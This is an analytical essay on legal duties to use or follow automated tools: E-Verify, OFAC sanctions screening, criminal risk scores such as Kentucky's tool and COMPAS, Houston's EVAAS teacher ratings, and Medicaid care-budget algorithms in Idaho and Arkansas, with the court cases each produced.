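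The U.S. *Illegal Immigration Reform and Immigrant Responsibility Act of 1996* set up E-Verify as a pilot program and barred the federal government from forcing most private employers to join. States could still require it, and the Supreme Court upheld Arizona's mandate in 2011, as the law firm Greenspoon Marder notes. By June 2026, four states required all employers to use E-Verify and six more required it of most employers above a certain size, according to Jimerson Birr's *E-Verify Update* (2026). Florida's threshold was 25 employees, and its House of Representatives had voted in January to remove that threshold.

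Many federal contractors must also use E-Verify. Betz and Mizell (2026), in *Trump admin targets federal contractors with $53B in E-Verify crackdown*, report that the government flagged 1,579 contractors in November 2026 for possible breaches of this rule. According to *E-Verify Enforcement* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, contractors that received the first letters have until 16 December to show that they comply or explain why the government's records are wrong.

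These are duties to use the tool, and the consequences of a negative result vary. If E-Verify cannot confirm a worker's eligibility, the employer must tell the worker, who may contest the result. The employer may not dismiss the worker over the result until it becomes final. Even then, the 1996 Act does not require dismissal, but an employer that keeps the worker must notify DHS and will be presumed, unless it proves otherwise, to have knowingly hired an unauthorised person. Ohio has come closer to imposing a duty to follow the result. Since March 2026, a nonresidential construction firm there has faced a penalty of $5,000 to $25,000 for each worker it keeps after a final negative result.

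Under the 1996 Act, an employer who gets a positive answer is presumed not to have knowingly hired an unauthorised worker, though the government may rebut this with evidence. A safe harbour also protects participants from liability "under any law" for what they do in "good faith reliance on information provided through the confirmation system".

The safe harbour protects employers from workers as well as from the government. If E-Verify wrongly rejects a citizen and her employer dismisses her in good faith once the result is final, the Act appears to block a claim against the employer. The Act gives her a second check by the agencies but no compensation. Woods Rogers cites studies suggesting that wrong results denied work to more than 130,000 citizens and lawful residents over ten years.

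### "Reckless reliance" in Old Orchard Beach

In May 2025 the police department of Old Orchard Beach, Maine, hired Jon Luke Evans, a Jamaican citizen, as a reserve officer for the summer. The department told the Bangor Daily News that Evans had shown the necessary identification. It also said that on 12 May the federal government had confirmed he could work, with a permit valid until March 2030. Immigration officers arrested him in July. They said he should have left the country in October 2023, and accused the department of "knowingly breaking the very law" it was supposed to enforce.

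Tricia McLaughlin, an assistant secretary at DHS, told a television station that the town's "reckless reliance on E-Verify" to justify arming Evans violated federal law. She said that employers still had a duty to verify that documents were authentic, and that the town had failed to make basic background checks. She also called E-Verify reliable and accurate. Police1 quotes the town manager, Diana Asanza, asking "what good is that system?" if employers should not trust it. ABC11's *ICE arrests Maine police officer* reports that DHS did not answer a request for documents showing that Evans was in the country unlawfully. WBUR (2025) reported that a judge allowed Evans to leave voluntarily in August.

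The statute gives the accusation little support. The U.S. Code makes it an offence to knowingly employ an unauthorised worker. The government's best option for meeting the knowledge requirement is "constructive knowledge", which Woods Rogers explains as the argument that an employer should have known. A federal regulation also mentions reckless disregard, but in its example the employer lets someone else bring an unauthorised worker into its workforce. To use constructive knowledge against the town, DHS would need a fact that should have alerted the police chief, such as a visibly altered permit, and McLaughlin's statement included none.

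She also overstated the duty to check documents. Under the 1996 Act, an employer has done enough if a document "reasonably appears on its face to be genuine" and appears to belong to the worker.

McLaughlin's phrase is relevant in one respect, because the safe harbour covers only good faith, which a reckless employer might lack. But Congress protected reliance on a confirmation, so reliance alone cannot prove bad faith. DHS would have to show that the town knew, or deliberately avoided learning, something that the database had missed. Because the safe harbour includes the words "under any law", it may also cover the arming of Evans, to which she objected.

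A 2009 study for the Department of Homeland Security found that E-Verify wrongly confirmed 54% of unauthorised workers, mainly because they used someone else's identity, according to Tsai's *Worksite Enforcement and E-Verify*. It was wrong about fewer than 1% of authorised workers. Those figures are old, but the department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the system still could not ensure accurate results, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Employers have used E-Verify for years* (2025). An employer who sees a genuine permit and gets a positive result has no obvious way to tell that a worker is using someone else's identity.

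James Cooney, a labour law expert at Rutgers University, told the Inquirer that employers who do more than the two procedures permit will often face accusations of illegal discrimination. But John Connolly, a compliance adviser, recommends in Wood's *E-Verify Under Scrutiny* that employers compare the I-9 with the worker's application, address and work history to see whether everything makes sense. Both pieces of advice may be sound, but a small police department might struggle to follow them together.

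Employers also can't rely on an E-Verify confirmation for as long as they once could. Since 2025 DHS has issued reports naming workers whose temporary permits it has revoked. Foley & Lardner's *DHS Expands E-Verify Status Change Report and Substantive I-9 Violations* advises that employers must check these reports, which appear about every two weeks, and recheck any employee named in them. An employer who ignores a July report would probably struggle to claim good faith based on a May confirmation.

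An employer that gets the right answer from E-Verify can still be fined for a mistake on Form I-9, such as a missing date. The fines run from $288 to $2,861 per form. In March 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) expanded the list of mistakes it can punish without first giving the employer ten days to correct them. Shen (2026), in *Request for ICE to Reconsider March 2026 Form I-9 Enforcement Policy Changes*, writes for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the agency has effectively removed a correction period that Congress granted in 1996.

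Indiana gives employers who use E-Verify more protection. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, an employer who used E-Verify has shown "reasonable diligence" and has not broken the state's ban on hiring unauthorised workers, according to Faegre Drinker's *The FAIRNESS Act, Indiana's New Immigration Law* (2026). The law also accepts other checks that match the industry's best practice, so employers have a strong reason to use E-Verify but are not required to.

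### Matching names against a sanctions list

US sanctions law bans Americans from dealing with people and companies on lists published by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The ban does not prescribe any software, but civil liability is strict, and a company with millions of customers cannot check them all by hand. In practice, it has to use an automated filter and decide how the filter should work.

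A filter that looks only for exact matches will miss a listed "Katherine Petrov" who opens an account as "Catherine Petrov", so most filters also look for near matches. They can remove punctuation, ignore capital letters and word order, and count how many letters must change to turn one name into the other (here, one). The company chooses how similar two names must be before an employee reviews them. If it accepts weaker matches, it will catch more listed people but also flag more innocent ones.

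Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 20 are on the list. A filter that catches 95% of listed people will flag 19 of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,980, it will produce about 10,000 false alerts, so about one alert in 527 will be correct. An employee who spends five minutes on each alert will need about 835 hours to review them all. Dismissing every alert unread would be right 99.8% of the time, but it would let through all 19 listed people the filter caught.

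The bank can change the settings, with results like these:

| Filter | Listed customers caught | Missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 19 | 1 | About 10,000 |
| Stricter name match: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 16 | 4 | About 1,000 |
| First filter, plus a matching birth year | 19 | 1 | About 200 |

The stricter match avoids flagging 9,000 innocent customers but misses three more listed ones, and the bank is strictly liable for dealing with them. The check in the last row does better because it also compares birth years. Its figures hold only if one falsely flagged customer in 50 shares the listed person's birth year, and if the bank and OFAC have recorded every birth year correctly. Real records contain errors, so a bank that required a matching year would miss some listed people.

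### Paying for missed matches and false ones

In February 2015 OFAC listed SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian company that sold apps through Apple's App Store, as a significant drug trafficker. Apple screened its app developers the same day, but its tool failed to match the name to "SIS DOO" in Apple's records because the capitals and full stops differed, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019). The addresses were identical. Apple also had the full name of the company's owner, whom OFAC had listed too, but it recorded the owner as an "account administrator" and did not screen everyone in that role. Apple made 47 payments connected with the apps while SIS was on the list, including some after it had identified the company with an improved tool in February 2017.

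Apple agreed to pay $466,912. The maximum penalty was about $74.3 million, but because Apple had reported itself and OFAC did not consider the case egregious, the calculation started at $576,434, half of what customers had paid Apple for the apps. OFAC did not have to prove fault to have a claim, but fault still affected the amount. OFAC held the repeated failures against Apple because they showed "reckless disregard" for the sanctions rules.

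That accusation has a better basis than the one against Old Orchard Beach. The town relied on a federal system that it could neither inspect nor adjust, whereas Apple chose its own tool, decided whom to screen, and could have tested whether the tool recognised a standard Slovenian company suffix.

OFAC had already penalised Cobham Holdings in 2018 after its screening found no match for a listed party (Report on Supply Chain Compliance, 2020). Neither Cobham nor Apple had a safe harbour like E-Verify's. In 2019 OFAC also published a framework for compliance programs. According to *Compliance lessons in recent Office of Foreign Assets Control enforcement* (2021), the agency would consider making improvements to such programs a condition of settlement. Apple's commitments included an annual review of its tool's logic and configuration, which is in effect a duty to understand the tool.

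A company that matches names loosely to avoid missing anyone may be liable to the people it wrongly flags. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sold lenders an add-on service that warned them when a customer's name matched one on OFAC's list. The service compared only first and last names. In 2011 a California dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after an alert appeared on his credit report, although he was not on the list. He sued on behalf of himself and 8,184 others with similar alerts under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires reasonable procedures to assure the "maximum possible accuracy" of reports. A jury awarded them more than $60 million.

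In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court decided five to four that most of the group could not claim damages for the inaccurate alerts. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 members to businesses, a harm the majority compared to defamation. The other 6,332 had a misleading alert in a file that no business had seen during the period covered by the case. The majority held that the risk of someone seeing it later was not a concrete enough injury for a damages claim in federal court. Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought it was enough that TransUnion had violated a right Congress gave each member.

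The decision restricted who could sue, but it did not approve matching by name alone. It may not help a customer whose own bank runs a crude filter, because TransUnion owed its duty of accuracy as a company that sold reports about people to others.

Banks must also watch for money laundering, which may not involve anyone on a list, so their software looks for patterns, such as frequent small transfers to a place with a known risk of child exploitation. Australian law requires each bank to monitor transactions with a program suited to its own risks, and to report international transfers to the financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC. In October 2020 the Federal Court of Australia ordered Westpac, one of the country's largest banks, to pay a penalty of A$1.3 billion for more than 23 million breaches. Westpac had failed to properly report over 19.5 million transfer instructions, and to adequately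 examine customers whose payments to the Philippines and elsewhere suggested possible child exploitation.

Westpac and AUSTRAC had agreed on the penalty before the court approved it. AUSTRAC complained partly that the bank had been slow to set up the right automated checks. Westpac introduced a suitable check for a cheap overseas payment service only in 2018, and did not extend it to its other payment channels at that time. The bank could not argue in its defense that it had followed the output of a compulsory program, because Australian law had let it choose the program.

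## Scores for defendants, prisoners and teachers, 2010 to 2026

A Kentucky judge who sets bail must consider the risk score that the state's pretrial officers supply and, unlike Westpac, cannot choose the tool. The score predicts whether a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest before trial. American officials have used such predictions since the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess devised a statistical method for parole decisions, according to *Privatizing Sentencing*, an article in the Columbia Law Review. Some models from the 1960s and 1970s were little help in deciding whom to release because they labelled up to 99% of the people studied "dangerous". By 2014 about 20 states used risk scores in sentencing, and many legislatures have since required judges to consider one.

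### How a risk score works

Developers of these scores typically start with records of past defendants and what they did after release. They use regression, a statistical method, to estimate how strongly each fact (such as a pending case) is associated with missed court dates or new arrests when the other facts are the same. They then turn the estimates into points.

Kentucky's pretrial agency built its own score this way from state records. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reproduces the 12 questions that the agency used from March 2011 to mid-2013. The last column below applies them to an invented man whom police arrest for shoplifting while he awaits trial in another case:

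| Fact about the defendant | Points | This man |
|---|---|---|
| No verified local address, or under 12 months in the area | 2 | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 | 0 |
| Current charge is a class A, B or C felony | 1 | 0 |
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 | 7 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or missed court before | 2 | 0 |
| Missed court before on a criminal traffic charge | 1 | 0 |
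| Misdemeanour conviction | 2 | 2 |
| Felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Conviction for a violent crime | 1 | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 | 2 |
| Conviction for felony escape | 3 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 13 |

Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, so this man's 13 points put him at the top of the moderate group. If he had once missed court on a criminal traffic charge, he would have 14 points and a "high risk" label. Pretrial officers told judges the level but not the points. A judge who heard "moderate" could not tell this man from someone with 6 points without asking about the facts behind the score.

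The "high risk" label describes a group. Suppose that 45 of every 100 released defendants with 14 or more points missed court or were arrested again. "High risk" might be a fair description of that group, but the other 55 did neither, and judges could not use the score to identify them in advance. Kentucky's judges did not see even a group percentage like this one, because the three levels ranked defendants without giving probabilities.

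### Laws that require a score

In June 2011 a new Kentucky law, House Bill 463, recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. Legislators wanted to reduce the cost of the state's growing jail population. Under the version in force in January 2025, which FindLaw reproduces, the court "shall consider" the risk assessment. If a defendant poses a low risk of fleeing, missing trial or endangering others, the court must release them without requiring money up front. If the risk is moderate, the court must do the same but also consider extra conditions, such as GPS monitoring or drug tests.

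This is a duty to use the score rather than to follow it, because the judge still decides how much risk the defendant poses. Overriding the score was also easy. According to Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a judge only had to give the pretrial officer a reason over the phone, which could be as short as "flight risk". Albright treats considering the score as compulsory from 2011. Under the opening provisions of that year's text, in Justia's *Pretrial release and bail options*, judges had to weigh flight and danger, with no mention of a score, but the express duty was in the statute by 2014. A bill drafted in December 2025 (Kentucky Legislature, 2025) would replace the separate findings about flight, appearance and danger with a single "low risk" category and make the terms of release depend partly on the charge.

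Kentucky has also used a score as a threshold. According to the law firm Adams Attorneys, a program that began in 2017 let people charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours leave jail before seeing a judge if they scored 2 to 7 on a newer tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Some people were excluded for other reasons. The tool's "low" category ended at 5, so the program covered some but not all people in the moderate category. Someone who scored 8 had to wait for a judge, who could still release them.

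Thresholds matter more in federal prisons. Under the First Step Act of 2018, prisoners earn time credits for taking part in approved programs and activities. Those whom a tool called PATTERN scores as medium or high risk can also earn credits, but they generally cannot use them to move early to a halfway house or home confinement unless the warden approves a petition. The warden must find that the prisoner would not be a danger to society, has made a good-faith effort to reduce the risk and is unlikely to reoffend. A prisoner whose score is wrongly high therefore has to persuade an official who has reason to fear blame for a bad release. In 2021 a review for the Justice Department found errors in how the department had built and scored PATTERN, and the department revised it.

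### What Kentucky's judges did

Most of Kentucky's judges already heard defendants' risk levels before June 2011, so the new law mainly added a recommendation. This let Albright separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction, using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. About 90% of defendants had low or moderate scores, but judges had granted release without money bail in only 32% of cases. To match that rate, the legislature would have had to stop recommending release at a score of 4 instead of 14. Either cut-off was compatible with the statistics, and the choice was political.

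After the law took effect, release without money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the high-risk defendants for whom the law recommended nothing. Part of this rise may have come from judges who had ignored the risk level until they had to consider it. Albright estimated that judges had used the level in about 80% of cases before the law. After allowing for the remaining cases, she attributed a 30% to 40% rise in cases near the cut-off to the recommendation itself. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points among people who faced misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, whom a judge would hardly need a score to recognise as low risk.

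But a 50% rise from 32% reaches only about 48%. By that rough calculation, judges still required money bail or refused release in about half of the cases in which the law recommended against doing either.

Albright argues that judges changed their decisions because the recommendation reduced their exposure to blame. A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released. After June 2011, a judge who released someone could point out that the legislature had recommended it. This is an inference, because the court data don't record motives, but new information is a poor explanation for the change, since most judges already had the prediction.

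Fear of blame can also make judges and prosecutors follow a harsh score. Albright describes a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a defendant on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained partly that the bail did not match the defendant's risk assessment. An official with the formal power to override a score may have good personal reasons not to use it.

Other research that Albright cites suggests that officials respond to a recommendation even when it is wrong. Bushway, Owens and Piehl found in 2012 that when officials miscalculated sentencing guidelines, the mistaken recommendation affected the sentence. Hausman found in 2024 that US immigration authorities released detainees half as often after their tool stopped recommending release, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

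An earlier brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia found little or no effect on incarceration rates, and wide differences between judges in how closely they followed the scoring tools (American Constitution Society, 2018). This is compatible with Albright's result, because she counted first bail decisions, and some of the defendants who avoided money bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home.

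### A secret score at sentencing

The Wisconsin judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had his risk score but no access to the formula behind it. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included results from COMPAS, a Northpointe program that rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He imposed six years in prison and five more under supervision.

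Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret. An expert for Loomis testified that the judge did not know whether the program had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides also disagreed about how the program took account of sex, and neither could inspect the formula to find out.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he had seen the same report as the judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers about matters such as his 12 earlier arrests. He could correct a wrong answer or argue that other facts made the score misleading. However, he could not check what the program did with the answers, so he could not have detected a faulty formula from the report, even if the list of arrests was accurate.

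The court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use its scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report must also carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, and that some studies suggest the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The judge must also be told that nobody had validated COMPAS on people in Wisconsin, and that its makers designed it for corrections staff and not for sentencing.

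These warnings are of limited use, because a judge who reads that a score may be too high for minority defendants does not learn by how much and so cannot correct for it. The restrictions are also hard to reconcile with Loomis's own case, because his judge had named the risk tools among the reasons for refusing probation. The justices relied on the judge's later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but Kentucky's judges could have sincerely said the same about a recommendation that changed their decisions.

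Chief Justice Roggensack, who agreed with the result, tried to clarify the rule by saying that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson also agreed with the result, but she wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers. They had also refused, over her dissent, to let Northpointe file a brief.

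The evidence on whether COMPAS worked was mixed. A New York study found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 report for California's prison department found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study for the same department found it reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. Abrahamson cited research in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. If that result holds generally, the secret formula added very little accuracy, and a court could have used one that Loomis's lawyer could work through on paper.

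### A secret score that cost teachers their jobs

A year later a federal judge in Texas ruled differently on another secret formula. From 2011 to 2015 Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS. The program compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the statewide average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers with results below −2 received the lowest rating, "well below".

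Under this system, a small change in the standard error could move a teacher into the lowest category even if students' growth stayed the same. If a teacher's students averaged 3 points less growth than expected, a standard error of 1.51 would give a score of −1.99, and a standard error of 1.49 would give −2.01. Only the second score falls in the lowest category.

Nine teachers and their union sued in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas. The district argued that the score was only "one factor" a hearing officer might consider before a dismissal. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith did not believe this. The district had made low scores an official ground for not renewing a contract. It had set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, defined "ineffective" by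 the EVAAS score and judged principals partly on whether the district met the goal. The district missed the goal by a wide margin, but about a quarter of the low scorers left in the 2013–14 school year. At least four teachers received letters citing low value-added scores as grounds for termination.

The teachers could also check much less than Loomis could. They received a general description of the method and a list of their students, but not the other test results that went into the calculation. SAS kept its code from the district as well, and the district did not check the scores or hire anyone else to do so. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores even with much more access than a teacher had. If someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because SAS would have to run the analysis again for the whole district. That would cost money and might change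 everyone else's scores.

Smith compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after a laboratory destroyed their urine samples. A federal appeals court had ruled in 1982 that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves, and that a description of the laboratory's methods was not enough. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because people broadly agree on how to detect cocaine but not on how to measure good teaching. He did not order SAS to reveal its formula. He wrote that if a public body bases dismissals on secret algorithms incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

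The decision mentions *Loomis* only in a footnote, as a case about a "non-determinative factor", but both public bodies had described their score as one factor among several. The Wisconsin justices accepted the sentencing judge's account of his reasoning, whereas Smith examined what the district had done with its scores. Smith's approach is the better test of whether a duty to use a tool has become a duty to follow it. However, it works best where an institution has left records such as targets and letters, and a judge sentencing one defendant leaves much less evidence.

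Smith let the teachers' due process claim go to trial, but he rejected their argument that the scores were too unreliable to use at all. One of their own experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results, and the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The ruling therefore protected the teachers against errors in calculating their scores, but not against the use of scores that measured teaching poorly.

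The parties settled in October 2017, before trial. The American Federation of Teachers said that the settlement ended the use of value-added scores to dismiss Houston's teachers "as a practical matter", since the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standards. One of the nine, Daniel Santos, was an award-winning teacher whom EVAAS had rated ineffective. The lawsuit sought an order against future use of the scores, not damages, so it could not compensate the teachers who had already left.

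### Who must show that a tool works, and who pays if it doesn't

A federal statute requires Canada's prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. A similar duty would have helped the Houston teachers with the argument they lost. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, complained that the service had assessed him with five psychological and risk tools without establishing that they were accurate for Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada agreed that the service had breached the statute. The service had known about the concern for years but kept using the tools without doing the research needed to resolve it.

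Ewert did not have to prove that any of his scores were wrong, which would have been very hard for a prisoner. The service, which held the data, had to investigate. To keep using the tools, it had to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. But the court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims and granted only a declaration that the service had broken the law. It did not order his release or award him damages.

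A mistaken low score can also do great harm, and the victim may be someone the tool never assessed. In 2017 New Jersey released a man without money bail, and a few days later he allegedly killed Christian Rodgers. The state used the PSA, which Kentucky later used for its release threshold. Rodgers's mother sued the foundation that had developed the PSA, claiming under New Jersey's product liability law that the tool was defective.

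In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that the PSA was not a product, because the foundation did not distribute it commercially and it was neither a tangible object nor much like one. The court treated it as information and guidance, which product liability law generally does not cover. The decision was not a binding precedent. A company that sells its tool, as Northpointe did, could not use the point about commercial distribution, but it could still argue that a formula is not a tangible object. American judges are generally immune from damages for their rulings, so a family in this position can rarely recover from the judge either.

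## Care budgets and debts that agencies could not explain, 2011 to 2026

Like Houston's teachers, disabled adults in Idaho were subject to a formula that nobody would show them. Their disabilities qualified them for an institution, but they had chosen to live at home or in the community. Medicaid, the American health program for people on low incomes, paid for the help they needed. In 2011 the state's Department of Health and Welfare told participants that it was cutting their budgets. It called the reasons "trade secrets", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group whose lawyers sued for them.

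### A fixed budget in Idaho

The tool worked by addition and subtraction, according to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). An assessor visited each person once a year and filled in a form of about six pages that covered matters such as eyesight, nursing and help with dressing. The software began with a set sum and adjusted it for each answer. For a woman known as K.C., it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then adjusted the total for her other answers. Anyone with the form could check the sum, but it didn't show why her age reduced her budget by more than $3,000.

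Idaho's rules told participants to treat the result as "a fixed amount" and plan their care within it. If the department rejected the plan and the participant appealed, the hearing officer could send the plan back for reconsideration but could not change the budget. Two program managers could raise the budget, but only if the participant's "health and safety" required more. The legislature had imposed that test in 2011 without defining it, so the managers used their own judgment, and they gave no reasons when they refused. About two-thirds of participants could also get a separate review because they needed more intensive support or help with a job.

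The department therefore had a duty to follow the tool, with a narrow override. It had previously offered a fuller human review, which raised 62% of the budgets reviewed. People with the worst budgets were presumably the most likely to ask for that review, so 62% is not the tool's overall error rate. The department's staff estimated that the tool gave an inadequate budget to 10% or 15% of the program's roughly 3,600 participants, or about 360 to 540 people.

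The data behind the tool were poor. The department started with 3,512 participant records and discarded about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Many of the others had identification numbers that matched nobody or gaps in the payment history, and one showed a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original number. The department argued that 733 was still a large enough sample, but sample size does not correct for records that are missing unevenly, and its own analyst found that one region was substantially underrepresented.

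No one had validated the tool in use. The department knew it should recalculate the tool every year but had not, and it had never counted how many people received too little. A manager testified that the department had intended to test the tool regularly, until lawyers advised it to stop testing or improving the tool during the lawsuit.

Judge Lynn Winmill applied the balancing test from *Mathews*. The department pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but he replied that "averages do not negate specifics". He held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property, which violated due process. He went further than the Houston judge, who later rejected a similar argument about the teachers' scores. The evidence may explain the difference, since Idaho had a high reversal rate and no tests to counter it.

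Winmill also objected to the secrecy of a 20-page booklet in which assessors scored each person's abilities and behaviour. Participants could look at parts of it but could not copy them, and hearing officers would not let them use it as evidence. The publisher feared that disclosure would reduce sales and allow people to be coached. Winmill thought a protective order and limited access would prevent most of that harm, while a scoring error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

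The judge gave the department 90 days to produce four plans: to improve and test the tool, to open the booklet to people who challenged a cut, to define "health and safety", and to find each participant a competent helper for an appeal. He did not ban the tool or award damages. An earlier injunction had restored budgets to their level before July 2011 and kept them there until the department could properly explain a reduction. The state also had to pay the participants' lawyers $400,234 in fees. The two sides agreed to a separate *Declaratory Judgment* (2019), which gave participants a right to inspect and copy the department's budget methods, software and data.

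### A replacement with a secret manual

The parties settled, and in January 2017 Winmill approved an agreement that required a new tool, with a target of two years. The department chose the Supports Intensity Scale, which an association of disability professionals publishes. In 2021 the participants' lawyers asked to see its manual, and the publisher refused. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled in 2023 that withholding the manual throughout the process "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", as the ACLU of Idaho reported. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho.

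In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill held the department in civil contempt because it had delayed the launch without asking the court for more time when new federal funding rules made the launch harder. The penalty was to pay the participants' lawyers for one year of monitoring. The department was not held in contempt for choosing a secret tool. A working group that included the participants' own lawyers had examined the options, and apparently nobody had thought to ask whether the manual could be public. After more than thirteen years with the case, Winmill wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise reforms of this kind.

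The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) described the state as "back to square one" by January 2026. It suggested withdrawing money that lawmakers had set aside for services under the abandoned plan, which would reduce payments to care providers. According to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, participants' budgets are meant to stay at the highest level they have reached since July 2011 until a new system is ready. The litigation has protected participants from the old tool's cuts, but the state still has no tool that it can use and explain.

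### Two grounds for challenging Arkansas's algorithm

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled or frail person needed. In January 2016 the state merged two care programs and began using an algorithm, Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), to decide instead. The federal Medicaid agency had approved the merger on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*.

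A nurse still asked the questions, but the algorithm used the answers and the person's diagnosis to assign the person to a group, which determined their hours of care. Most people could get fewer than 40 hours a week, though those who met special criteria, such as needing a machine to breathe, could get more. The old limits had been 48 hours in one program and 56 in the other. When a court later stopped the algorithm, the state asked whether nurses could decide again. A federal official answered that the state "may not use nurse discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who represented recipients, replied that federal regulations did not require an algorithm and that the official may not have known all the facts. State officials believed that they would lose federal money if they let nurses decide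 again.

Ethel Jacobs, who was about 90 and had Alzheimer's disease, would have gone from 46 hours of care a week to 35. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, would have gone from 56 to 32, a cut of 43%. Both needed almost constant care, according to the lawsuit described in Davis's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. About 4,000 of the program's 8,000 recipients faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by one of their lawyers.

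Some cuts followed correctly from the formula, because the state had chosen a less generous one. Others came from programming errors. Lecher (2018), in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, reported for The Verge that the software did not code cerebral palsy properly, which gave hundreds of people wrong results, mostly too low. A recipient who was told only the new number of hours could not tell whether the formula or a programming error had caused the cut.

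The first lawsuit concerned what the state had told each person. Ledgerwood won an administrative appeal because the state had not adequately explained his cut, and he then dropped out of the suit. Jacobs went to trial. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2016), Judge D.P. Marshall ruled that the state's notice to her violated the Due Process Clause and the Medicaid Act, but he rejected her claim that the program lacked ascertainable standards. He had already refused to stop the state from using the assessment tool. The state could therefore cut her hours as soon as it gave an adequate explanation, but she died a week after the judgment.

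The state paid $83,787 towards her lawyers' fees and costs, according to Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016).

Ledgerwood and six others then sued in a state court in January 2017, arguing that the agency had adopted the algorithm without properly notifying the public. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven, who alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled for them. He found that the agency's public notice had not referred to the specific nature and significance of the change, and he barred the algorithm statewide until the agency adopted it lawfully.

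The orders in the two states required quite different things:

| Order | Ground | What the agency had to do | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, federal court, 2016 | Due process | Improve and test the tool, open the booklet, define the appeal standard and find helpers | Set budgets with a reliable tool |
| Arkansas, federal court, 2016 | Due process and the Medicaid Act (individual notice) | Explain Jacobs's cut before making it | Use the algorithm, including on her |
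| Arkansas, state court, 2018 | State rulemaking law (public notice) | Stop using the algorithm for everyone | Adopt the same algorithm after proper notice |

Griffen's order helped the most people but was the easiest to undo, because it did not depend on whether the algorithm was any good. Within days the agency readopted the algorithm through an emergency rule. Griffen suspended that rule and held the agency in contempt. The state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding five to two because the emergency rule complied with his order, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*. In the meantime the agency said it had no lawful way to assess anyone, and by June 2018 it had 870 unprocessed applications. The ruling protected people already receiving care but contributed to delays for new applicants.

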